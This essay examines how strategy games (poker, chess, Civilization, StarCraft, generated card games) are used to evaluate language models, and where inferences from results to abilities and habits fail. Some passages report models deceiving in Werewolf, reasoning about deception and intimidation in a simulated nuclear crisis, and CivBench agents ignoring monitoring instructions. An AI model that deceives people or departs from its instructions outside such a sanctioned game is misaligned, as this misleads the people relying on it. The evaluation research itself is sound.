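# Evaluating language models by how they play strategy games: what game performance measures and where the inference breaks down

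## Why language models are tested with games, and what a result is meant to show

A large language model is a computer program that developers train first to produce text, using a very large body of writing, and then to follow instructions. Researchers and AI companies test these models by having them play strategy games such as chess, poker, Diplomacy, Civilization and StarCraft. They use the results to draw conclusions about skill, such as whether a model can plan many moves ahead, and about habits, such as whether it attacks or plays safe when it has the choice. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, run a public platform for these contests called Game Arena, and independent developers run many smaller ones.

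The results go out of date within months. In *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Chen (2026) reported that leading models had barely been able to win the single-player card game months earlier, but now won more than 90% of attempts at its easiest setting and up to 20% at its hardest.

### How a language model plays

A language model takes in text and returns text, so it needs other software, called a harness, to connect it to a game. *Game Reasoning Arena* (Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev, 2025) describes a typical harness, which runs on OpenSpiel, Google DeepMind's open-source collection of games. OpenSpiel tracks the position and enforces the rules. On each turn, the harness writes a prompt that contains the position, the legal moves and, in some games, a summary of earlier play. The model writes out its reasoning and then names a move in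 a fixed format. The harness extracts the move, checks that it is legal and passes it to the game. After the opponent replies, the harness writes the next prompt, and the cycle repeats until the game ends. A language model that acts repeatedly in an environment like this is called an agent.

Some tests depart from this cycle. StarCraft is a war game that runs in real time, so the game continues while a model writes. Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* (2026) measures play under this time pressure. Older models tended to play as if the game were turn-based and lost their armies while still thinking. None of the models tested, including OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable, got past beginner level. McPheeters's *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (2026) uses StarCraft to measure programming instead. Each model had one hour to write a program that then played the game without the model's involvement.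 In October 2026, the programs by GPT-6 Astra, the best-performing model, won 7% of their games against the three strongest human-written programs.

### The basic terms, in one hand of poker

Cipolina-Kun and colleagues' sample prompt comes from Kuhn poker, a two-player game with only three cards, the Jack, Queen and King. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. The first player checks (adds nothing) or bets one more chip. After a check, the second player has the same choice. A player facing a bet either calls (matches it) or folds (gives up the pot). If nobody folds, the higher card wins. In the prompt, the model holds the Jack and the opponent has checked. The model can check too and lose the chip it has already put in, or it can bet and win the pot if the opponent folds.

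The opponent holds either the Queen or the King, and the model is not shown which. This is a game of **imperfect information**, meaning that players cannot see everything that matters. Chess is a game of perfect information because both players see the whole board and know every earlier move.

A **policy** is a player's complete rule for what to do in every situation it can meet. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) described two simple policies, which he called strategies. One player numbers the legal moves and always makes the first, and the other numbers them and picks one at random. Both are complete policies, but terrible ones. A good policy for the second player in Kuhn poker is also short. After a check, the player bets with the King, checks with the Queen and bets with the Jack one time in three; after a bet, the player calls with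 the King, folds the Jack and calls with the Queen one time in three.

To see why the second player bluffs with the Jack one time in three, suppose the first player has checked a Queen and now faces a bet. If the second player never bluffs with the Jack, the bet must come from the King, so folding loses one chip while calling loses two. If the second player always bluffs with the Jack, the bet is equally likely to come from the Jack or the King, so calling breaks even on average while folding loses one chip. Folding the Queen in the first case and calling with it in the second are each part of a **best response**, the policy that earns the most against a given opponent's policy.

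If a player holding the Jack bluffs one time in three, bets come from the King three times as often as from the Jack. Over four such bets, calling loses two chips three times and wins two chips once. That is an average loss of one chip, the same as folding, so the first player can no longer gain by switching. When neither player can gain by changing only their own policy, the two policies form an **equilibrium**. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, make the same observation about full-sized poker, where a competitive player has to bluff but would do badly by bluffing all the time.

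Betting the Jack is an example of **aggression**, which means attacking or taking a risk for a larger gain when a safer move is available. Checking it is an example of **caution**, which means choosing the safer move instead. Neither is an error in itself, because the better move depends on the opponent. Against an equilibrium opponent, betting and checking both lose one chip on average. Against an opponent who calls every bet, betting loses two chips, so checking is better. Against an opponent who always checks first and then folds every Queen to a bet, betting wins one chip half the time and loses two the other half. That is an average loss of half a chip, so betting is better.

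### Programs built for one game

Shannon's paper contained most of the argument for testing machines with games. He wrote that the rules and goal of chess are sharply defined, that the problem is neither trivial nor hopeless, and that people generally suppose playing well takes thought. Even at the start of the field, he hoped that a solution would help with more important problems, including telephone routing, military decisions and logical deduction.

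For the next half century, researchers mostly built specialised programs. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5. It evaluated 200 million positions a second, according to the company's history of the machine, *Deep Blue*. It did this partly on custom chips that engineers had designed to recognise chess patterns and assign values to them, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How IBM's Deep Blue Beat World Champion Chess Player Garry Kasparov*. Twenty years later, Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a poker game with about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points. Libratus computed a policy for a simplified version of the game in advance and worked out finer detail during play.

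AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), fits the pattern of specialist programs less neatly. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, stresses that a single architecture mastered chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but DeepMind trained it separately for each game. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for the conventional program Stockfish. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that Ataraxos, a more recent specialist program trained on 163 million games of self-play, beat a four-time world champion of Stratego, a hidden-piece board game, by 15 games to one, with four draws.

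A language model is trained for general use, so the same model that plays chess may also review contracts. This is why its play matters, since using a language model makes little sense if the goal is good chess. When Game Arena opened in August 2025, Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* acknowledged that Stockfish or AlphaZero would beat every leading language model. The gap has since closed in small games. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament of twelve models between April and September 2026 on card games newly generated by a program. On 27 games for which they could compute an exact equilibrium, the frontier models earned as much as equilibrium play does, while weaker models lost to it.

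### The case for games

Advocates of testing language models with games point to the faults of ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The answers may be in a model's training data, and once most models score close to 100%, the test no longer separates them. Human judges can replace the answer key, but then the result depends on their taste. Google argues that games avoid these problems. A game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so nobody has to grade it. Difficulty rises with the strength of the opponent, so the test gets harder as models improve. Evaluators can also read a model's written reasoning alongside its moves.

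In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) adds that different games exercise different skills. Chess requires planning with everything in view, while poker requires weighing risk with the opponent's cards hidden. In Werewolf, a party game of concealed roles, some players must lie and the others must catch them, so researchers can watch a model deceive without harm to real people.

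These are good reasons, but each is weaker than it first appears. The rules determine who won, but not whether the winner played well. Because opponents keep improving, the test has no ceiling, but a rank among this month's models also has no fixed meaning. Protection against memorised answers is weakest in the most famous games. Shadarevian and colleagues point out that such games often appear in the training data, which makes contamination (the presence of a test's content in what the model learned from) hard to rule out. They therefore use generated games, whose solutions no model can have memorised.

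Google goes further and calls planning and adapting under pressure in a game "analogous to the thinking needed to solve complex challenges in science and business". The analogy may be right, but supporting it requires evidence from outside the game, which more matches can't provide.

### From a result to a claim about behaviour

People who use games to evaluate language models usually reason in the same steps. They treat the result of a match as evidence of how well the model played, and the quality of play as evidence of a general ability or disposition. They then use that ability or disposition to predict how the model will behave outside the game.

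*I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026), by a developer who builds AI for governments, describes an agent playing Civilization, a game in which players develop rival nations over hundreds of turns and can win in several ways. The agent led in trade and was close to a diplomatic victory, but for about a hundred turns it missed the spread of French culture across the map. On turn 305 it destroyed Toulouse with nuclear weapons, but France still won.

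The result is that the agent lost. To conclude that it played badly, we have to rule out bad luck and a faulty harness. The developer says that every tool the agent had built to respond failed, which leaves some doubt about how much of the loss was due to judgement and how much to software. To conclude that bad play reflects a trait, such as a habit of overlooking slow threats or of reaching for extreme measures when cornered, we need many games and varied situations. The developer also extends the result to real government, describing sustaining a plan, holding a goal across hundreds of decisions and noticing change as "what governing is". But a nuclear strike in Civilization is a legal move with no victims, and a model may treat it that way.

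Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why such arguments can fail even when every study in them is sound. Evidence for two separate inferences supports chaining them together only if the conclusion of the first is the starting point of the second. Suppose that chess ratings predict results in other board games, and that models that do well in a business simulation also give good business advice. A chess rating would still be no reason to follow a model's business advice, because nobody has shown that results in board games predict results in the simulation.

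Reynolds also borrows a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who showed that the same observations always fit several generalisations. A run of chess wins fits "plans well", "plays chess well" and "remembers many published chess games", but these descriptions lead to different predictions about a game with unfamiliar rules. Broader descriptions are harder to establish. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies the theory of educational and psychological testing to machine learning, holds that more abstract inferences depend on stronger conditions and so need more evidence.

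### Capability and propensity

The third stage of the argument can be a claim about either capability or propensity. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, define a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a stricter definition of capability, on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Having a capability is therefore different from displaying it on a given occasion.

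They also relate differently to success. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, begin with the standard model from educational testing, in which the chance of success on a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the ability of the test-taker, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the change from failure to success, and σ a curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. For a propensity they multiply two such curves:

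P = A · σ(a(θ − b<sub>l</sub>)) · σ(a(b<sub>u</sub> − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and A only rescales the curve so that it peaks at 1. Success is likely when θ lies between the lower limit b<sub>l</sub> and the upper limit b<sub>u</sub>, and less likely outside them. They illustrate this with a choice between a sure $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which pay $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless chooser takes the 1% chance and an over-cautious one takes the sure $10, so both make less on average than they would with the 50% chance.

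A single match can support a claim about what a model is able to do, but not about how it prefers to play. If a model finds a forced checkmate five moves deep, that shows it is able to find one, unless it remembered the moves. It doesn't show that the model prefers to attack, since a cautious player of the same strength would make the same moves.

A poor result can also understate what a model can do. In 2025 the media company Every had models play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest in early twentieth-century Europe. Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* reports that the models kept ordering their units to hold, although a player must expand to win. The team then rewrote the instructions three times, making them more aggressive each time. Mistral-Small's share of hold orders fell from 58.9% to 45.8%, then to 40.8%, then to the mid-20s, and more of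 its moves succeeded. The early games were fair evidence of what the model tended to do under the first instructions, but they did not show that it was unable to attack. A claim that a model cannot do something is therefore reliable only if there was enough elicitation, meaning effort spent on prompts, tools and practice to bring out the model's best.

The same episode complicates claims about propensity, because the tendency changed with the wording. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found this on a larger scale when they instructed twelve models to be more or less averse to risk. In eleven of them, measured risk aversion correlated with the instructed level at 0.90 or higher. A propensity measured in a game should therefore be attributed to the model together with its instructions, at least until someone has varied them. That applies to *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), in which models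 led two fictional nuclear powers through a crisis. Payne collected some 760,000 words of their reasoning about trust, deception and intimidation, and sees implications "far beyond national security".

A game also reveals a model's propensity only when the model has a real choice. Brown and Sandholm note that in two-player Texas hold'em, a two and a seven of different suits is considered the worst starting hand, and that any action except folding loses more on average. A model that folds it every time may be timid or may know that folding is the best play. To find out which, the test has to include hands worth raising.

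## Choosing a game that calls on the ability in question

A game tests an ability only if players need that ability to do well. Chess can't show whether a model bluffs well, because both players see every piece. An evaluator therefore has to start with the ability and look for a game that requires it.

### Properties that matter

Hidden information makes players work out what an opponent might hold and disguise what they hold. Chance is a separate property, since backgammon has dice but both players see the whole board, while Stratego has hidden pieces and no dice. Chance makes players weigh probabilities. It also makes results depend less on good decisions, so evaluators need more games to tell skill from luck.

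The number of players changes what good play means. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side wins what the other loses, an equilibrium policy cannot lose on average against any opponent, provided the players take turns in each seat. That guarantee no longer holds with three or more players, because two of them can combine against the third. Success then depends on choosing allies and, if the players can talk, on persuading them. In Werewolf, which depends heavily on talk, Kelly reports that the two leading models in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, detected when players' votes contradicted their public claims and used these contradictions to win over teammates.

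The length of the game also matters. A hand of Kuhn poker ends after at most three actions, while a game of Civilization lasts hundreds of turns. Only the long game tests whether a model can stick to a plan. But a long game gives one result for hundreds of decisions, so it is hard to tell which decisions mattered.

In a small game, a computer can find an equilibrium and the exact value of every move. Evaluators can then score each decision by its **regret**, the value of the best available move minus the value of the move chosen, given what the player could know. In the Kuhn poker example, against an opponent who calls every bet, betting the Jack loses two chips and checking loses one, so the bet has a regret of one chip. Evaluators often have to give up exact scores to use a richer game. Nobody can compute perfect play for chess, so they rely on a strong program such as Stockfish to evaluate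 moves. They have no comparable standard for Diplomacy or Civilization.

Even in a suitable game, the ability may not come from the language model. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) describes Queen, a model that Princeton researchers released in October 2026. Queen is rated 2697 on the Elo scale, which ranks players by their results against one another. It contains a network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which is rated 2987 by itself. Without that network, the language model was rated 514 and lost all 32 games. Queen's rating is good evidence that it can put a chess program's judgement into words, but not that it can plan.

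### When the model already knows the game

Familiarity with the game is a more common problem, because a model may recall good moves instead of reasoning about the position. The Spectator reviewed the games from Kaggle's exhibition chess tournament of August 2025, in which OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final. Almost all of them opened with the Sicilian Defence, a widely analysed reply for Black. The opening moves were often sensible and the serious errors came later, as one would expect if the models remembered openings but had to work out the rest.

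Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that chess has about 10<sup>47</sup> possible positions, which "virtually eliminates data contamination concerns". That is true of memorised positions, but openings recur from game to game, and published advice about tactics and endings applies to positions that nobody has reached before. In *Cards Against Contamination*, Alrashed, Wang and Orabona (2026) object on these grounds to all tests that create new instances of a well-known game, since the best strategies stay the same and are widely available on the web. They also found the text adventure Zork in C4, a large collection of web text that developers use for training.

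To measure the effect of exposure, Alrashed and colleagues trained a small model, SmolLM3-3B, on 10,000 examples, including 2,000 expert games generated by a search program, with commentary on each move. The model's win rate in the researchers' own card game rose from 16% to 30%. They call this contamination, but the experiment doesn't separate remembering from learning. The model may have become a better player, or just better at writing its moves in the required format. The experiment does show that a little training can nearly double a score, so a comparison of two models on a famous game may measure how much of that game was in each model's training data.

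### Obscure games and secret cards

The simplest remedy is to pick a game that few people write about, such as the card game Earthborne Rangers, which Epoch AI uses. This only reduces the problem, because the rules and some discussion may still be online.

Alrashed and colleagues wrote a new game, TCG-Bench, in the style of the trading-card game Magic: The Gathering. Each player starts with ten life points and tries to reduce the other's to zero. The game's software is public, but the 30 cards used for testing are private, and the team can replace them if they leak.

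Seventeen models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3 Mini, played more than 50,000 games against a program with adjustable strength. For each legal move, the program plays out the rest of the game at random a set number of times, then picks the move that won most often. The models won 35.8% of games on average when the program used one playthrough per move, and 2.5% when it used 1,000. Alrashed and colleagues conclude that the models played worse than a random player.

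Part of that weakness came from formatting, because the harness played a random legal move whenever it could not parse a model's answer. Parsing the answers more leniently raised Qwen3-235B's win rate against the two-trial opponent from about 20% to about 33%.

Testing can also make the private cards less secret, because the prompt has to describe them and a company that runs a model on its own servers receives those descriptions. Qwen3-235B won only about 19% of games with the public set, but that set is harder, so comparing this with its win rate on the private set can't show whether the private cards have leaked.

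### Changed rules and changed names

Another remedy is to alter a familiar game. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is a draw between perfect players, but on a 4×4 board where three in a row still wins, the first player can always win. They take one of the four central squares and then a neighbouring central square, making a pair with both ends open, and the opponent can block only one end. A model that relies on training text about the ordinary game will wrongly predict a draw.

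Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, used 121 grid games of this kind, most of them new. They asked the models to predict each game's outcome and rate how much fun it would be, without playing it. More than 450 people answered the same questions. For 78 of the games, the researchers could estimate the result of perfect play. GPT-5's predictions were close to that result in 88% of these games, compared with 83% for o3 and 69% for the human participants. GPT-4, answering without written reasoning, scored 60%, hardly better than the 57% from simulating random moves.

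Models that answered without reasoning made similar predictions, even when they came from different companies, but their predictions were far from both human judgement and perfect play. Collins and colleagues suspect that the models had absorbed the same ideas about fairness from similar training data. Altered games are useful because they expose guesses based on such ideas. The study also shows why an evaluator must decide what counts as a good answer. GPT-5 was closer than o3 to perfect play but further from people's predictions, and there is no correct answer to how fun a game is.

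A third study, *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026), changed the names in game descriptions but kept the logic of each game the same. It used 35 games written in the Game Description Language, a formal notation for the starting position, the legal moves and the effect of each move. If a description contains the word "rook", a model may recall how rooks move without reading the rule, so the study replaced the names with random strings, numbered placeholders (term1, term2) or unrelated dictionary words such as "chair".

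One study tested four models on following the rules of games, not on winning. In one task, the model was given a position and a move and had to write out the next position. In others, it had to list every legal move or work out the position after several moves. A program computed the correct answers, and the models' answers were scored in two ways. The Jaccard index divides the number of facts that appear in both the model's answer and the correct one by the number that appear in either. The stricter score counts only answers that are completely right. If a position consists of 64 facts and the model gets one wrong, the two answers share 63 of 65 distinct facts, so the Jaccard index is 0.97 and the strict score is zero.

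With the original names, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a completely correct next position 95.6% of the time and a complete list of legal moves 83.9% of the time. In chess, it listed all the legal moves in only 15% of positions, so training on a lot of text about a game does not guarantee that a model can apply its rules correctly. The next table gives the share of completely correct positions after five moves.

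| Model | Original names | Random strings | Numbered placeholders | Dictionary words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% | 64.3% | 58.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 41.1% | 42.7% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Świechowski and colleagues describe the loss as mild and infer that the models did not need to have seen the games before. That is reasonable for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-OSS 120B lost about four fifths of its score even with random strings. The drop is also not a clean measure of contamination, because meaningful names help even a reader who has never seen the game keep track of the pieces. Dictionary words lowered all four models' scores the most, probably because the words' ordinary meanings interfered.

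A model's expectations about a game can interfere with its play even when nobody has disguised the game. The description of one trading game, *farmers*, left out two rules that common sense would suggest. The Gemini models played as though those rules applied, although Gemini 2.5 Pro could point out the omission when asked about it.

### Newly generated games

GENSTRAT, Shadarevian and colleagues' system, generates both the rules and the strategic problem. Each game is a two-player, zero-sum card game with hidden information, and Kuhn poker is one of the simplest examples. The generator first lays out the phases of a game, such as betting rounds, auctions, simultaneous choices and chances to peek at a card. It then chooses the deck, the hand sizes, the scoring and the conditions that lead from one phase to another, and writes a rulebook. Automatic checks reject games that run too long, have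 phases that almost never occur or let one seat win more than 65% of decided deals under random play. Of 12,351 candidates, 2,000 passed, and the researchers picked 50 of these that differed from one another as much as possible.

One of the 50 games uses eight cards: the tens, jacks, queens and kings of two suits. Each player gets three cards and ten chips. Between two rounds of betting, a player may peek at an opposing card, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. At the end, a hand scores the sum of its ranks, plus three for a pair of jacks and minus three for each king. A model can't have read a guide to this game, but it can still apply what it knows about betting in general. Shadarevian and colleagues accept this because they want to measure transferable knowledge.

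They describe every game on five axes, which they calculate from simulated play without any language models:

- State space is the number of distinct situations that players meet in 3,000 random deals, on a logarithmic scale.
- Temporal contingency is the degree to which the best move now depends on what happens later. If a bet always earns one chip more than a check, this is zero. It is high if later cards and moves decide which of the two is better.
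- Opponent dependence is how much the comparison between moves changes from one opponent to another.
- Information is how many more chips a player wins by planning around its own cards than by ignoring them.
- Precision is the cost of narrowly missing the best move, for instance by betting one step too much.

Nine models played in April and May 2026, and three more joined in September. The researchers dealt each game twice with the same random seed and had the models swap seats, so that neither gained from better cards. After they discarded faulty matches, 40,412 matches remained. They gave each model a strength α, in chips per game, such that model i's expected margin over model j is α<sub>i</sub> − α<sub>j</sub>. GPT-6 Astra came first at +0.72, followed by GPT-5.4 at +0.64 and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro at +0.63. The uncertainty is too large to rank these four. Llama 3.3 70B was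 far behind at −2.56.

The axes help identify what the ranking measures. The gap between the best and worst models was 1.8 chips on the third of games with the least temporal contingency and 5.0 chips on the third with the most. Higher stakes explain some of the increase on harder games, but a gap remained after the researchers adjusted for them. By contrast, the gap between strong and weak models shrank as opponent dependence rose. Every match was a single deal and the models had no memory of earlier ones, so they had little chance to study an opponent. GENSTRAT is therefore a good test of planning under uncertainty but a poor test of adaptation to a particular opponent.

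In the 27 games the researchers could solve exactly, the frontier models broke even against the equilibrium and the three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra chose a zero-regret move in 99.1% of its decisions.

This does not mean that the models play an equilibrium themselves. In Kuhn poker, for example, always bluffing with the Jack loses nothing against an equilibrium opponent, but other opponents can exploit it. The strongest models almost always repeated the same answer in situations where an equilibrium player would vary. Shadarevian and colleagues estimated that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal from this against the top models. But the estimate assumes that the model's other moves follow the equilibrium, and the hardest games, on which models differ most, were too large to solve.

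The researchers also tested whether the ranking holds for games outside the benchmark. Their predictions for ten new betting games had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual results, where 1 means identical order. They then used the same software to build six games of other kinds: three card games, a board game, a market and a negotiation. The correlation across these six was 0.95.

The correlation between the betting games and the six new games might reflect only general ability, since good models tend to be good at everything. To check, the researchers controlled for each model's rank on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between models' answers. The correlation was still 0.90. This is better evidence than most game benchmarks offer, but it rests on only ten models, and the confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00. People's preferences are also an imperfect measure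 of general ability. And because all the games came from one engine, some of the shared skill may be in reading its rulebooks.

Generated games can introduce errors. The researchers found that 12 rulebooks misstated when a player pays a hidden cost. When they corrected the errors and reran the games, no model moved more than one place in the ranking, but a smaller test might be less robust.

### How quickly a verdict ages

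In 2025, Liu and colleagues ran 13 models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, through more than 800 games of chess. None beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur, and a few did worse than a player choosing moves at random, mainly because they forfeited games with illegal or unreadable moves. The researchers concluded that the models' strategic reasoning was inadequate. They published the results at a major conference in July 2026, after newer models had replaced the ones they tested.

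Scores on an unchanged test rose over that period. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) consists of 100 positions, each with a single best move. To avoid known openings, Epoch AI's program plays the first six moves for each side at random. It then lets Stockfish play on at varying strength and picks positions where Stockfish missed the only best move. In December 2025, the best model solved fewer than 40% of the puzzles. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 64%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

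For comparison, Epoch AI gave five experienced chess players 20 puzzles each. The best two solved 75% and the weakest 40%, on a sample somewhat harder than the full set. In seven months, the best model went from below the weakest of these players to somewhere in the middle. Scores on the second version of the test, which Epoch AI released in October 2026, are not exactly comparable with the earlier ones.

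Ratings from different sources are harder to combine, because an Elo rating is meaningful only within the group of players it was calculated from. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1869 Elo on a chess leaderboard in April 2026, and Maia-1100 is rated about 1600 on a website for human players, but these ratings don't show that Gemini would beat Maia-1100.

A new game prevents a model from recalling the answer, but it can become too easy just as fast. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of original puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between requests. To keep a test difficult, evaluators need a game they can make harder through a stronger opponent,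 more complex generated rules or built-in difficulty levels like those Chen used in Slay the Spire.

### Matching the question to the game

| Question about the model | Properties the game needs | Games that have them |
|---|---|---|
| Can it plan when everything is visible? | No hidden information or chance; unfamiliar positions | Generated chess puzzles; new grid games |
| Can it weigh risks when facts are hidden? | Hidden information, chance and stakes | Poker; GENSTRAT's betting games |
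| How close is it to perfect play? | Small enough for a computer to solve | Kuhn poker; the 27 solved GENSTRAT games |
| Can it follow unfamiliar rules exactly? | Formal rules, disguised names and a program that checks answers | Renamed games in the Game Description Language |
| Can it discover rules for itself? | No instructions; room to experiment | ARC-AGI-3 |
| Can it use cards it has never seen? | Private or newly written content | TCG-Bench |
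| Can it deceive, or detect deception? | Secret roles and open discussion | Werewolf |
| Can it negotiate and manage alliances? | Three or more players who can talk and whose interests partly overlap | Diplomacy |
| Can it keep to a plan for a long time? | Hundreds of turns, with effects that build up slowly | Civilization |
| Can it decide under time pressure? | A game that continues while the model thinks | StarCraft |
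| Does it lean towards caution or aggression? | A real choice between a safe and a risky move, each sometimes better, with values the evaluator can compute | Kuhn poker and other solved betting games, against varied opponents |

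## Connecting the model to the game: what it sees, how it moves and how long it may think

An evaluator has to connect the model to the game through a harness, and a fault in the harness can look like a strategic decision. A model that never attacks may prefer safety, but the harness may also have failed to show it the enemy, rejected its attack orders, or cut off its answer and played a default move.

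### What the model sees

A chess harness can put the whole position into every prompt, but Civilization VI is too large for that. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) lets the model choose what to look at, and the model receives almost no information that it does not request. A separate benchmark for multiplayer Civilization has the same name. The model has 76 tools, which are commands that it issues through a standard interface between language models and other software. Some tools move units or choose what a city builds, and 27 of them report on the state of the game. Fixed code turns each report into text, so the same query in the same position always returns the same answer.

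*I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke*, Wilkinson's post about an early version of this harness, describes a general overview only four lines long. It covers the turn, the score, income, current research and the number of cities and units, but leaves out the map and any enemies. In one position, an enemy infantry unit stood two tiles away, and the agent could find this out only by requesting the list of its own units. A human player would have seen the enemy on the screen without trying. Wilkinson uses the term "sensorium effect" for the agent's blindness to anything it doesn't ask about. Someone watching a replay could easily think the agent had seen the threat and decided to ignore it.

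The wording of a report may also affect how a model plays. CivBench's unit list marks possible targets with "CAN ATTACK", and its diplomacy report marks a rival with 1.6 times the agent's military strength as "MUCH STRONGER", after two exclamation marks. These labels help a model that would otherwise overlook what a number implies. They may also encourage it to attack weak units and avoid strong rivals, in which case some of its apparent caution comes from the label. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested how the presentation affects behaviour. An evaluator who wants to measure caution could run the same positions without the labels.

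### Why the agent lost to France

In the game that ended with the destruction of Toulouse, the agent's most obvious failure was in perception. CivBench has a tool that reports every player's progress towards each of the six kinds of victory. Every model receives a playbook of more than 200 lines, which recommends using this tool every 20 turns. An agent that followed the advice would have checked five times during the hundred turns in which French culture spread.

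But the agent chooses what to look at, so it can miss information because it planned poorly. Wilkinson describes another game in which an agent playing India built a strong scientific economy while France spread Catholicism for 76 turns. The agent had tools for tracking religion and standing instructions to use them. It seems to have focused on its own route to victory and not checked whether another player was winning.

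The nuclear strike is the hardest part of the Toulouse game to interpret, although it looks like the clearest choice. By Wilkinson's account, it was too late for a peaceful response and the tools for making one had failed. The strike counts as aggression only if the agent had a safer move, which is unclear. It could perhaps have ignored France and kept pursuing its own diplomatic victory. Whether that was better depends on how many turns each side still needed, information the agent may not have had. France finally won by a different route from the one the agent was trying to block, which suggests that the agent still had an incomplete picture of the game when it launched the weapons.

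An evaluator could separate these explanations by replaying the game from saved positions. One replay would start around turn 200, with a report on French culture added to the prompt. If the agent then responded in time, it originally failed because it hadn't looked. Another would start just before the strike, with the peaceful tools repaired. If the agent still launched the weapons in most repeats, that would be evidence of a preference for force, at least in that position. Replaying a few turns is much cheaper than playing more full games, which cost $31 to $229 each in CivBench and take two to eight hours.

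### How often agents fail to look

In April 2026, Andrews and colleagues ran 23 full games against Civilization's built-in opponents, and the models won three. Claude Opus 4.6 won two of its eight games, Gemini 3.1 Pro won one of six, GPT-5.4 won none of eight, and Kimi-K2.5 lost its only game. All three wins came through science on the standard map. On a second map, where conquest was the only way to win, the models lost all four games. There were too few games to rank the models, and Andrews and colleagues do not try to do so.

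The models used tools for monitoring rivals and victory conditions in only about 1% to 2% of their calls. They checked progress towards victory once every 30 to 75 turns, although the playbook advised checking every 20. In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed, at least 20 turns before the end, that a rival was threatening to win. In eight of those defeats, the model didn't check during the last 20 turns. Four of the eight were GPT-5.4's, three were Claude's and one was Gemini's.

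Since the models had the tool and the advice, Andrews and colleagues interpret the missing checks as departures from instructions, not a lack of ability. The figures don't show that more checking would have changed the results. In the other 12 defeats, the model checked during the last 20 turns and lost anyway. It may have checked too late, or seen the threat and had no good answer. The study also didn't test a simple scripted player with the same tools, which would have shown how much monitoring a competent player needs.

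### What the model remembers

A long game produces more text than a model can read at once, so the harness has to drop some of it. CivBench has the agent write a diary entry each turn, including concrete plans for the next five to ten turns, and lets it read old entries.

Andrews and colleagues also used the diaries to compare plans with actions. They used another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to extract 142 commitments, such as "Found second city", from 13 games and to judge whether the agent had carried them out. A person independently labelled 100 of them and agreed with the model on 92. A completed commitment scored one point and a partly completed one scored half a point. After ten turns, the average score was 48% for Claude Opus 4.6, 63% for GPT-5.4 and 66% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. More time helped only a little, and after 20 turns the agents had still not acted on 27.5% of the commitments.

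When an agent plans an attack and then doesn't carry it out, it may have lost its nerve, forgotten the plan, failed to get a command to work or found a good reason to change its mind. The score doesn't distinguish between these causes. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to read the log entries between the plan and the missed action, and check whether the plan was still in the text that the model received.

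Memory problems can also look like recklessness. In Brood War Bench, Swerdlow noticed that Codex, OpenAI's software for running its models as agents, often divided a StarCraft game among several subagents. One managed the economy, another produced the army and a third commanded it. They shared little information, so the commander sent each new unit into battle immediately, without knowing that the others were planning a larger force. In a replay, the player appears to throw away its army one unit at a time, though no agent had considered waiting for a stronger attack and decided against it. When Swerdlow helped direct the subagents, they coordinated better and timed their attacks better.

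### What happens to an illegal move

The harness has to turn the model's answer into a legal move. In *Beyond Scaling*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a war game called STAR in which two models command equal armies on a hexagonal grid and see only part of the map. The harness checks every order. An attack, for instance, is legal only if the target is within range and the unit has an action point left. Among the four text-only models whose errors they analysed, 19% to 32% of tool calls failed.

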